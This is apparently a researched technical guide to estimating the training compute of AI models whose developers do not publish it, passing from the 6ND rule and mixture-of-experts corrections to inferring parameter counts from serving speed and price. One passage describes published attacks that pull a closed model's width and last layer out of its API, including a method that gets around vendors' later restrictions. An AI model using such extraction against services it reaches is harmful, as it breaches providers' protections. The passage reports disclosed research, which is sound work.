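# How to estimate the training compute of AI models whose developers do not publish it

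## What training compute is and how outsiders estimate it

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The largest models take more than 1e25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A model's developer has the figure or can easily work it out, but many developers have stopped publishing both the figure and the facts others would need to calculate it. Outsiders therefore estimate it from indirect evidence, such as the size of a data center, a remark about cost or the model's test scores.

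### How training uses up arithmetic

A language model is a huge formula whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. N is the number of parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, which are often parts of words, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. For each token, the computer runs the formula forward to predict what comes next, then works backward through it to find how each parameter should change to improve the prediction.

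Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, puts the forward pass at about two operations per parameter per token and the backward pass at about twice that. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, which gives the 6ND rule that training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 1e11 × 1e13 = 6e24 FLOP.

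A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so training it takes less compute than its size suggests. Only these active parameters go into the formula. If a model has a trillion parameters and 50 billion of them are active, using the full trillion makes the estimate 20 times too high.

Training starts with pretraining, usually the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything afterwards, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces the attempts that score well. For a long time, estimators could ignore post-training because it used comparatively little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training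 until around September 2024, when "reasoning" methods made it worthwhile to use far more in post-training.

All this arithmetic runs on specialized chips, whose speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). People often confuse this rate with FLOP, which is an amount. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format. No training run reaches that peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The share of the peak that goes to useful model computation is called utilization. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives 30–50% as typical of large runs. At 40%, one H100 running for an hour (an H100-hour) performs about 1.4e18 FLOP, so ten thousand H100s would reach 1e25 FLOP in about a month.

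Mixing up units can make an estimate wrong even when the underlying figures are certain. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition as one combined step. Chip makers and Epoch AI count that step as two FLOP, but some papers and software tools count it as one, which halves the total. Older papers may give compute in petaflop/s-days, each worth a little under 1e20 FLOP.

### What belongs in the total

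Training compute here means the total FLOP of the final training run, the one that produced the released model, including both pretraining and post-training. It excludes experiments and abandoned runs, and so leaves out most of what a company spends on research computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, which is also Chinese. Because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations than of spending.

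A developer may also use a large model to write synthetic training data for a smaller one, or may distill the large model, which means training the small one to imitate it. It's debatable whether the large model's compute then belongs in the small one's total. European regulators count the compute used to generate synthetic data, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reported, and for a distilled model they also count the compute of the original, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A developer's official figure under EU rules could therefore be well above a correct outside estimate of the final run.

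Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Anyone comparing two published compute figures should first check that they cover the same training stages.

### The scale

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper whose largest model took about 7e18 FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1e25 FLOP, about three million times as much. It also gives estimates of 3.8e25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a speculative 1.5e26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.6e26 for xAI's Grok-3. Of these four estimates, only the one for Llama is based on a known parameter count and dataset size. The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

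Grok 4 dates from 2025, and larger runs have very likely happened since. They are missing from the record because outsiders don't have enough information to estimate their compute. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reviewed a timeline of the leading models and found no compute figure that came directly from a developer. Almost every model from the past year lacked even a crude estimate.

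### Who withholds the figures, and who wants them

Some developers also withhold the inputs needed to estimate compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Hardware is disclosed slightly more often, but Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no information on the chips used for at least 40% of top models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025), developers' average openness score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque.

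Models improve because developers use more compute and because they find better methods. Researchers who study trends want compute figures so they can separate these two causes. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argues that the balance between them matters for future progress because compute depends on chip factories and power plants that take years to build, while better methods face no such physical limit. Without compute figures for the newest models, outsiders can't tell which of the two produced the latest gains.

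Forecasters need numerical estimates of training compute. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a question about whether anyone will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027, and it uses Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 as the existing record.

Several laws also set thresholds for training compute. According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining frontier model*, the main ones are 1e25 FLOP in the European Union and 1e26 in California and New York. Above the EU threshold, regulators presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must notify the European Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. The Commission also uses a much lower threshold, 1e23 FLOP, to help decide whether a system counts as a general-purpose model, according to its *General FAQ*. California's total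 includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025).

Regulators can demand the true figure from a developer, but everyone else who wants to argue about thresholds has to estimate it. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed US threshold of 1e25 FLOP, arguing that it is about 100 times below the training compute of leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put those models at roughly 1e27 FLOP. That figure may well be right, but it is twice the largest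 public estimate, and no developer has published a figure that would confirm or refute it.

### Epoch AI's database

Most of the training compute figures in public debate come from Epoch AI, which maintains a database of more than 3,700 machine learning models going back to 1950. Its staff copy the figure from the developer's publication when they can and otherwise estimate it. Most entries include a note on the reasoning and a label for how far off the figure might be, from a factor of 3 to a factor of about 30.

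The notes are the most useful part for judging an estimate, because they show whether a figure rests on a technical report or on a rumor. Many other sources use the database, including Our World in Data's chart of training compute and the RAND question. Two articles that agree on a model's compute may have copied the same entry, so their agreement is not evidence that the entry is right.

### The routes to an estimate

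There are five routes, and which one is open depends on what the developer has let slip.

| Route | What it needs | Typical error | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | Active parameters and tokens processed | Within 2x if the developer published both; otherwise as wide as the guess that fills the gap | First choice, mostly for models with openly published weights and a technical report |
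| Chips and time | Number and type of chips, training time, number format, utilization | Within 3x if only utilization is missing; up to about 30x if chips and time are guesses too | When the training cluster is known or someone has reported on it |
| Cost | Dollars spent on the run, price per chip-hour, chip type, utilization | About 3x for a vague phrase such as "a few tens of millions" | When an executive or a financial filing gives a cost |
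| Relative claims | A stated ratio, and the compute of the earlier model | The earlier model's error, plus the vagueness of the claim | When a developer compares a new model with an old one |
| Benchmark scores | Scores on several tests, and other models with known compute | 2.2x on average, 5x in bad cases; unreliable for reasoning models | When nothing else is available, or as a check |

The error for counting operations comes from a comparison in Epoch AI's guide, which applied the first two routes to a few models whose developers had published enough for both. The two estimates for each model never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. When both routes are possible, Epoch AI prefers counting operations because the chip route nearly always requires guessing utilization.

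The 3x for cost is based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's comments suggested that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI converted this into a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, about 3x either way from the geometric midpoint. The benchmark figure is an average over models with known compute. Epoch AI left out each model in turn, then predicted its compute from its scores. This is easier than estimating the compute of later models, because a model released a year later, with better training methods, will reach the same scores with less compute, and the method will overestimate it.

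### Why errors multiply

The first three routes all use multiplication and division, so errors in the inputs multiply. If the chip count and the training time are both twice too high, the answer is four times too high. Estimators therefore state errors as factors. "Within a factor of 3" for an estimate of 1e26 means between about 3e25 and 3e26.

Errors partly cancel when they are independent, since one input may be too high while another is too low. If the inputs are uncertain by factors k₁, k₂ and so on, the combined factor k is roughly

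ln k = √( (ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + … )

If three inputs are each accurate to within a factor of 1.5, the formula gives a combined uncertainty of a factor of 2.0. In the worst case, with all three wrong in the same direction, the result is off by 1.5³, or about 3.4. If one of the three is instead uncertain by a factor of 5, the formula gives 5.5. Nearly all of that comes from the one bad input, so refining the other two would barely reduce it. The formula also understates the uncertainty when errors share a cause. For example, a source who exaggerates the size of a cluster may also exaggerate how long the run lasted.

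An estimate of training compute that is accurate to within a factor of two is a good result. It requires three inputs of a quality that developers seldom provide, and even two sound methods applied to fully documented models can differ by a factor of 1.7. It is also precise enough for many purposes. Frontier compute grows fivefold a year, so a factor of two amounts to about five months of growth, while a factor of 30 amounts to more than two years. An estimate of 5e26 FLOP with that accuracy puts a model safely above California's threshold.

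Outside estimates are not precise enough to show whether some models close to a compute threshold are above or below it. When Epoch AI searched in 2025 for models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, it listed 33 that probably were, and another 22 that it believed were below that threshold but could not confidently rule out.

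## Counting operations from parameters and tokens

Counting operations relies on the 6ND rule. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set out the rule in a study of how language models improve with size, and researchers still use it almost unchanged.

### Where the six comes from

A language model is mostly a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer that receives 1,000 numbers and produces 1,000 has a million weights, because each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. These weights are the layer's parameters. For each token, the chip multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, or two million for this layer. The forward pass of a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N operations per token.

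The backward pass involves two calculations in each layer. The first finds how to change each weight. The chip multiplies the weight's input by the error at its output and adds the product to a total for that weight. The second finds how the layer's inputs should have differed, which the chip uses to correct the layer below. It multiplies each weight by the error at its output and adds up the products. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations.

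Training compute ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6 × N × D

Epoch AI points out two small departures from this count. The first layer doesn't need the second backward calculation because there is no layer below it. The chip also has to update the weights, but it does this once per batch of text, and a batch for a large model holds millions of tokens, so the update adds negligible computation per token.

### Counting the tokens

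D counts repeated tokens, so it can be much larger than the dataset. If a developer trains on 2 trillion tokens three times, D is 6 trillion. Developers sometimes repeat only part of the data. For *CWM* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter coding model, Meta's researchers made one to four passes over each dataset in the second stage of pretraining.

The dataset can also be much larger than D. *ÜberWeb* (2026) describes work on a 20-trillion-token dataset, but the two DatologyAI models in its compute table, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, processed only 1 trillion tokens each. Using the figure in the paper's title as D would overestimate their compute by a factor of 20.

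When a developer doesn't state D, it can be calculated by multiplying the batch size by the number of training steps. The original transformer trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, so it processed 7.5 billion tokens. Some developers give the batch size in fixed-length sequences of text, which has to be multiplied by the number of tokens per sequence. DeepSeek-V3's largest batches held 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or about 63 million tokens.

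Published batch sizes can contain errors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives one batch size as "8M sequences of 8,192 tokens". This must mean 8 million tokens in total, because the paper lists the batch size after a later doubling as 16 million tokens. Taken literally, the passage would make D thousands of times too large.

Padding tokens also count toward training compute unless the software skips them, because chips do the same work on padding as on real text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) padded or cut every fine-tuning example to the same length.

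### A dense model: Llama 3.1 405B

The training compute of Llama 3.1 405B is easy to estimate. The model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, and Meta published both its parameter count (405 billion) and the number of tokens it was trained on (15.6 trillion).

6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 = 3.79e25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8e25. The match shows that an outsider can reproduce the official number, but the agreement isn't independent evidence that the number is right, since Meta probably used the same formula.

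### A mixture-of-experts model: DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, lists 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion parameters active for each token, and 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens. The 6ND rule uses the active parameter count and the number of tokens.

6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13 = 3.3e24 FLOP

In 58 of the model's 61 layers, most of the parameters are in 257 small networks called experts. One expert processes every token. For each token, a small router also picks 8 of the other 256, and the remaining 248 are not used in either the forward or the backward pass.

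Using DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count gives 6.0e25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high. That estimate would put the model above Llama 3.1 405B and at six times the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP. Its actual compute is about a third of the threshold, so Epoch AI leaves it off the list of models above 1e25 FLOP.

If a developer publishes the layer sizes but no active count, an outsider can add one up. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the sizes for DeepSeek-V3, which give these sums:

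| Part of the model | Parameters (billions) | Used for each token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 58 layers | 656.5 | 23.0 |
| Attention, 61 layers | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary feed-forward networks, first 3 layers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output matrix | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Input embeddings | 0.9 | none (a table lookup) |
| Total | 671.0 | 36.6 |

Attention and a few other parts run for every token, so the share of active parameters is larger than the share of active experts. Assuming the two shares are equal (9 of 257 experts, or 3.5%) gives 23.5 billion active parameters, which is over a third too low.

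A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute. According to the figures in *ÜberWeb*, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters but took 1.7e24 FLOP to train, about half as much as DeepSeek-V3, because it processed 36 trillion tokens.

### The attention correction

The largest omission from 6ND is part of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The attention layers first use their parameters to produce lists of numbers for each token, which 6ND includes. The model then compares the lists of different tokens and combines information from the relevant ones. These steps multiply the lists by one another rather than by parameters, so 6ND leaves them out.

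Let S be the length of the training sequences, d the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it) and L the number of layers. Comparing a token with one earlier token takes about 2d operations, and blending in that token's information takes another 2d. A token has S/2 earlier tokens on average, so the forward pass takes 2Sd operations per layer. The backward pass takes twice that. The total is the formula that Meta's team derives in *CWM*:

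Extra FLOP per token = 6 × S × d × L

Some papers use 12 instead of 6 in the formula. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) traces the difference to how researchers count comparisons between tokens. A language model can compare each token only with earlier ones, which rules out half of the possible comparisons in a sequence. The formula with 12 includes that half, while the formula with 6 leaves it out on the assumption that the software skips those comparisons, as efficient software does.

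A standard transformer has about 12 × L × d² parameters. Dividing the extra FLOP by 6N then gives a handy test of whether attention matters:

Extra FLOP ÷ 6N ≈ S ÷ (12 × d)

Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384 and did most of its training on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The correction for attention is therefore about 4%, but it would be 67% at 131,072 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their sequences had only 1,024 tokens.

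Attention takes up a larger share of compute in small models because their widths are small. In *ForgeTrain* (2026), it accounts for 18.8% of all operations in a model with half a billion parameters and sequences of 4,096 tokens. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) reports 25–47% for a range of small models at the same length, but its formula includes comparisons with later tokens, which the models cannot use. The highest share is about 83%, in *DiffuMamba* (2025), for a transformer with roughly 1.3 billion parameters and sequences of 65,000 tokens. That model generates text by diffusion and attends to both earlier and later tokens, so it uses all the comparisons.

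The simple formula also assumes that the lists in the attention layers are, taken together, as long as the model is wide. In DeepSeek-V3 they are much longer. Each layer has 128 attention heads, which are separate comparison mechanisms, and each head compares lists of 192 numbers and blends lists of 128. The general formula is:

Extra FLOP per token = 3 × S × L × heads × (numbers compared + numbers blended)

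For DeepSeek-V3 at 4,096 tokens, this comes to 3.1e10 FLOP per token, or 14% of 6N. The simple formula would have given 5%.

### Smaller corrections

A model starts by looking up each token in a table of embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens. The lookup takes no arithmetic, so the table's parameters don't belong in the count. At the end, a matrix of the same size turns the result into a prediction, which does take arithmetic. Some models use the same parameters for both, in which case the full parameter count is the right one to use.

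*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N, while the researchers who trained DeepMind's Chinchilla model included them. The choice hardly matters for large models. Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a width of 16,384, so its embedding table holds 2.1 billion parameters, or 0.5% of the model. For a very small model, including or excluding embeddings can change the estimate by half.

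Recomputing activations also adds operations. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass needs. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so some developers discard them and calculate them again when needed. Recomputing all of them means a second forward pass, which raises the total from 6ND to 8ND. Meta avoided this when training Llama 3 on sequences of 8,192 tokens. DeepSeek recomputed only a few steps that take little compute, which added about 3%, judging by the model's published dimensions. Estimators normally leave recomputation out because utilization includes only the computation the model requires. An estimate based on the operations the chips performed would include it.

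DeepSeek-V3 also had an extra layer during pretraining that learned to predict the token after the next one. Users can discard this layer when they run the model. The count of 37 billion active parameters evidently excludes it, since the main model alone has 36.6 billion. The layer's dimensions suggest that it raised pretraining compute by about 5%.

Many models process images and sound with a separate network called an encoder, which has its own parameters and number of inputs. The estimator therefore applies the rule separately to the encoder and the rest of the model, then adds the results. Epoch AI includes the compute used to pretrain such components in a model's total.

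The factor of six can also change when part of a model stays fixed. When Meta experimented with adding vision and speech to Llama 3, it trained connecting layers and left the language model's parameters unchanged. For each token, a fixed parameter still requires two operations in the forward pass and up to two more to pass the error back, but none to work out how it should change, so the total is at most four.

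### Adding up the training stages

Developers often train a model in stages that use different data or longer sequences. The total compute is the sum of the compute for each stage, and the attention correction has to use each stage's sequence length.

After pretraining, DeepSeek trained its model for two more phases of 1,000 steps each to extend its context, the amount of text it can take in at once. The first phase used 1,920 sequences of about 32,000 tokens per step, and the second used 480 sequences of about 128,000, so each processed about 63 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, the two phases together took 2.8e22 FLOP, or less than 1% of pretraining compute. Counting attention operations raises the estimate to about 1.1e23 FLOP, or 3%. DeepSeek reports that context extension took 4.5% as much chip time as pretraining, which is much closer to the estimate that includes attention.

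Llama 3.1 405B's long-context stage used about 800 billion training tokens and raised the context length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six steps. Meta does not make clear whether the 15.6 trillion training tokens include these. If they are additional, the stage would have added 3.2e24 FLOP with every sequence at the maximum length. The real figure must be lower, because the length rose gradually and Meta stopped tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence, which removes many comparisons between tokens.

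| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 3.8e25 | 3.3e24 |
| Attention in main pretraining | +1.6e24 at most (4%) | +4.5e23 (14%) |
| Long-context stages | +3.2e24 at most (9%) | +1.1e23 (3%) |
| Extra prediction layer | none | +1.5e23 (5%) |
| Corrected total | 4.3e25 at most | 4.0e24 |

Both corrections, even the 22% for DeepSeek-V3, are small next to the uncertainty in most estimates of closed models. Most published figures also use plain 6ND, so correcting one model and not the others makes the comparison worse. The corrections are worth adding when a model is close to a legal threshold, or when the comparison is between a long-context model and a short-context one.

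Post-training adds to the compute total. The same rule applies to fine-tuning on examples, which for *CWM* used 100 billion tokens, under 1% of the 13 trillion used in pretraining. Reinforcement learning requires a different calculation because the model also generates the text it learns from.

### When to count layer by layer

The shortcut fails for some models, and the estimator has to add up the operations in each layer. Epoch AI publishes a table of formulas for calculating them. For example, a layer that fully connects n inputs to m outputs takes 2 × n × m operations per token, and an embedding lookup takes none. Multiplying the total across layers by three gives the number of operations needed to train on one token.

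Epoch AI adds up the operations in each layer of the original transformer and gets 3.1e8 per token for the forward pass. Multiplying by 3 to include the backward pass, and by 7.5 billion tokens, gives 7.0e18 FLOP. The 6ND rule with the full 213 million parameters would give 9.6e18, nearly 40% too high, because it counts the embedding tables, which make up more than a quarter of the model.

By contrast, the rule underestimates compute for small models with many narrow layers. *Don't be lazy* (2025) includes a model that is 256 numbers wide and 63 layers deep. It has 75.5 million parameters, of which 49.8 million are outside the embeddings, and it processed 1.5 billion tokens. The rule gives 6.8e17 FLOP with all the parameters and 4.5e17 without the embeddings. The paper's detailed count is 1.25e18, almost twice the higher figure, mainly because of attention.

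Models with unusual attention designs also need a detailed count. In three quarters of *CWM*'s 64 layers, attention is limited to 8,192 tokens, while the rest allow up to 131,072. For sequences of the maximum length, the simple attention formula would add 161% to 6N, but counting the two kinds of layer separately adds only about 55%. This is an upper bound, since only about 30% of the documents in that training stage exceeded 65,000 tokens.

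The rule fails for networks that use the same parameter many times on one input. Image models, for example, often have convolutional layers, which slide small filters across a picture. Suppose a layer has 16 filters with 125 parameters each and applies them at 200 × 200 positions. It has only 2,000 parameters but uses each one 40,000 times per image, so the forward pass takes 1.6e8 operations rather than the 4,000 given by the rule. Epoch AI therefore recommends counting two operations per connection, which works whether or not a network reuses its parameters.

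Published formulas need checking. This filter example comes from Epoch AI's guide, whose main table has the correct formula for convolutional layers. But the worked example below it and the table in the database documentation both square the picture's height and width and leave out the filter size. As a result, the worked example gives 1.0e12 operations, about 6,400 times too many.

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) includes short Python functions that estimators can use to count a transformer's operations from its dimensions. Software profilers, which try to count operations automatically, are less reliable. Epoch AI found that they can overcount or undercount, and that they ignore some kinds of operation altogether.

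For an ordinary large transformer, none of this is necessary. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) finds that once N includes the output matrix, attention is the only non-negligible source of error in 6ND. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla paper, likewise describes the contribution of embeddings as small for large models.

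### Why Epoch AI prefers this method

If an estimator working from chip time assumes 30% utilization and the truth is 50%, the estimate is 40% too low. Using N and D avoids this guess because the developer chose both values, and when the model's weights are public, anyone can check N by counting the parameters.

Disruptions also affect this method less. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, most of them due to hardware faults. Chips waiting for a repair add chip-hours but no useful operations. The operation count also doesn't depend on the number format. DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in an 8-bit format, which in theory doubles a chip's speed compared with 16 bits, so someone estimating from chip time has to know the format.

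For most leading closed models, though, N and D are themselves guesses, and no correction for attention makes up for a bad one.

### Common mistakes

- Using total parameters for a mixture-of-experts model. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 comes out 18 times too high.
- Using the size of the dataset for D. This gives too low a figure if the developer repeated data, and too high a figure if the model saw only part of it.
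- Counting a multiplication and an addition as one operation. The opposite mistake is also easy to make: Kaplan and colleagues describe the 2N of the forward pass as "add-multiply operations", but the 2 already counts both, so doubling it again is wrong.
- Using 2ND, which covers only the forward pass. It is the right formula for running a model on D tokens, but a third of what training takes.
- Reading a batch size in sequences as a batch size in tokens, or the reverse. The error is a factor of thousands, so a comparison with any similar model will reveal it.
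- Leaving out a training stage, or counting it twice because the developer's token total already includes it.
- Mixing attention formulas. An estimate with 12 × S × d × L will be higher than one with 6 × S × d × L for the same model.

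## Estimating parameter and token counts that were not published

When a developer publishes neither N nor D, outsiders can still use the 6ND rule if they estimate both. N is easier to estimate because a model's size affects how fast it runs, what it costs to serve and how many facts it can store. The effects of D are much harder to observe, so estimates of it rely mostly on leaks, the developer's other models, or an assumed number of tokens per parameter.

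### Parameters from serving speed

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. This usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so on the same hardware a larger model writes more slowly. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for a dense model on one chip:

Time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

The first term is the reading time, where p is the number of bytes per parameter and B is the chip's memory bandwidth in bytes per second. The second is the arithmetic time, where b is the number of requests the chip handles together and C is its speed in FLOP/s. Splitting the model across several chips divides both terms by the number of chips, but the chips lose time exchanging results. For an ordinary transformer, Erdil approximates this loss as 8 microseconds × layers × (√chips − 1).

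Llama 3 70B is a good test because its size is public. Fireworks, a company that serves open models, ran it at about 150 tokens per second, or 6.7 milliseconds per token. Suppose Fireworks used eight H100s, each of which reads 3.35e12 bytes per second, and stored each parameter in two bytes. The model has 80 layers, so communication between the GPUs takes about 1.2 milliseconds per token, which leaves 5.5 milliseconds for reading the parameters.

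N ≈ 0.0055 × 8 × 3.35e12 ÷ 2 ≈ 7.4e10

The resulting estimate is 74 billion parameters, which is very close to the true count, but partly by luck. Assuming one byte per parameter would give 147 billion, and assuming four chips instead of eight would give 40 billion. For Llama 3 8B, which Fireworks ran at 400 tokens per second, the original assumptions give 27 billion, more than three times the true count. Someone estimating a closed model doesn't know the chip count or the number format.

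Providers can also change the generation speed without changing the model. Many use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. If this triples the speed, the estimate of N is too low by a factor of three. Long prompts slow generation and make the estimate too high, because the chip must also read stored data about the earlier text.

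Mixture-of-experts models add a further problem. For a single request the chips read only the active parameters, which is the number the 6ND rule needs. A busy service handles many requests at once, though, and they call on different experts. Each token in DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of the 256 experts that the router chooses among, so if 64 tokens picked at random they would need 87% of them:

1 − (1 − 8/256)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.87

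When the chips read most of a sparse model's parameters at every step, a parameter count estimated from generation speed falls somewhere between the active and total counts, and outsiders can't tell where.

### Adding the price

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil 2024, Epoch AI) contains the best-known size estimates for closed models. At the time, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply H200 chips, at $3 an hour, could serve scaled-down copies of GPT-4, and judged that a copy about one-eighth the size matched GPT-4o's speed and price. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, so the estimate for GPT-4o is about 200 billion. Erdil warned that this could easily be wrong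 by a factor of two.

The evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is smaller than the original GPT-4 is weaker. Anthropic served it at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens, and Erdil guessed that it has 400 billion parameters. But Erdil acknowledges that a very well optimized setup might have served even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. The 400 billion figure depends mainly on assuming that Anthropic charges a large markup.

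A model's price per token reveals little about its parameter count unless its speed is also known. If a million tokens sell for $10, that pays for 12,000 seconds on an H200 rented at $3 an hour, or 12 milliseconds per token. In that time, the chip at its peak speed could do the arithmetic for a model with 5.9 trillion active parameters. Companies also set prices for commercial reasons, which weakens any estimate that relies on price, including the forum estimates of Anthropic's Claude Opus models.

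Even if the 200 billion figure for GPT-4o is correct, it isn't enough to estimate training compute, because it refers to total parameters and compute depends on how many are active for each token. GPT-4 reportedly used 280 billion of its 1.8 trillion parameters per token. A 200-billion-parameter model with the same proportions would use 31 billion, while a dense one would use all 200 billion. Trained on the same number of tokens, the dense model would require more than six times as much compute.

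### Hardware limits

A model's speed on known hardware can rule out some parameter counts. In 2023 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, calculated that eight H100s could not run a dense model with a trillion parameters at 33 tokens per second. It estimated a practical limit of about 300 billion parameters in the feed-forward layers. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older A100 chips, so if the model had more than a trillion parameters, it had to be sparse.

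The memory of the chips that run a model limits its total parameter count. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. If half of that stores parameters at half a byte each, they can hold 640 billion parameters. A rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips has about 14 terabytes, enough for 14 trillion parameters on the same assumptions, and a developer can link several racks. This limit was useful for estimating the size of models from 2023 and 2024, but it rules out hardly any plausible size for a model released in 2026.

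### Recovering the width

For a short time, outsiders could measure the width of some closed models almost exactly. A language model's last layer turns a list of h numbers, where h is the width, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so each list of scores is that long, but at most h of these lists can be linearly independent because each is computed from only h numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected scores for more than h prompts and counted the independent lists. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, they counted 2,047.

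*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's small ada and babbage models, and extracted the entire last layer of both for less than $20. According to a blog post of the same name, the team also recovered the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed, but agreed not to publish it. A separate study, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), put that width at probably 4,096. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so the study guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo has a similar number of active parameters.

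The approximation from the previous section, N ≈ 12 × layers × width², requires the number of layers as well as the width, and it doesn't account for unused experts. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, it gives 38 billion parameters. That happens to be close to the model's active parameter count, but the total count is 18 times larger.

The method relied on a feature that let users adjust the scores of chosen tokens. Google and OpenAI restricted it after the team warned them, and Anthropic had never offered it. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets around these restrictions using only the probability of each generated token and the time the model takes to begin its answer. Across 32 open models, its width estimates were off by 23% on average. For models above 3 billion parameters, its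 parameter counts were off by about 53%. That is good for this field, but the attack takes more than 200 billion tokens of queries, which would cost more than $2 million at $10 per million tokens.

### Testing what the model remembers

Two methods from 2026 estimate a model's parameter count using only its answers. They assume that a model with more parameters can store more facts or memorize more text.

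*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates parameter counts from how accurately models answer questions about obscure facts, such as the founding years of minor institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Models cannot work these facts out by reasoning, so better training methods should not help much. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Li used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models, with a 90% interval of about a factor of 3.2 either way. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Estimates above a trillion are especially uncertain because only two of the open models are that large.

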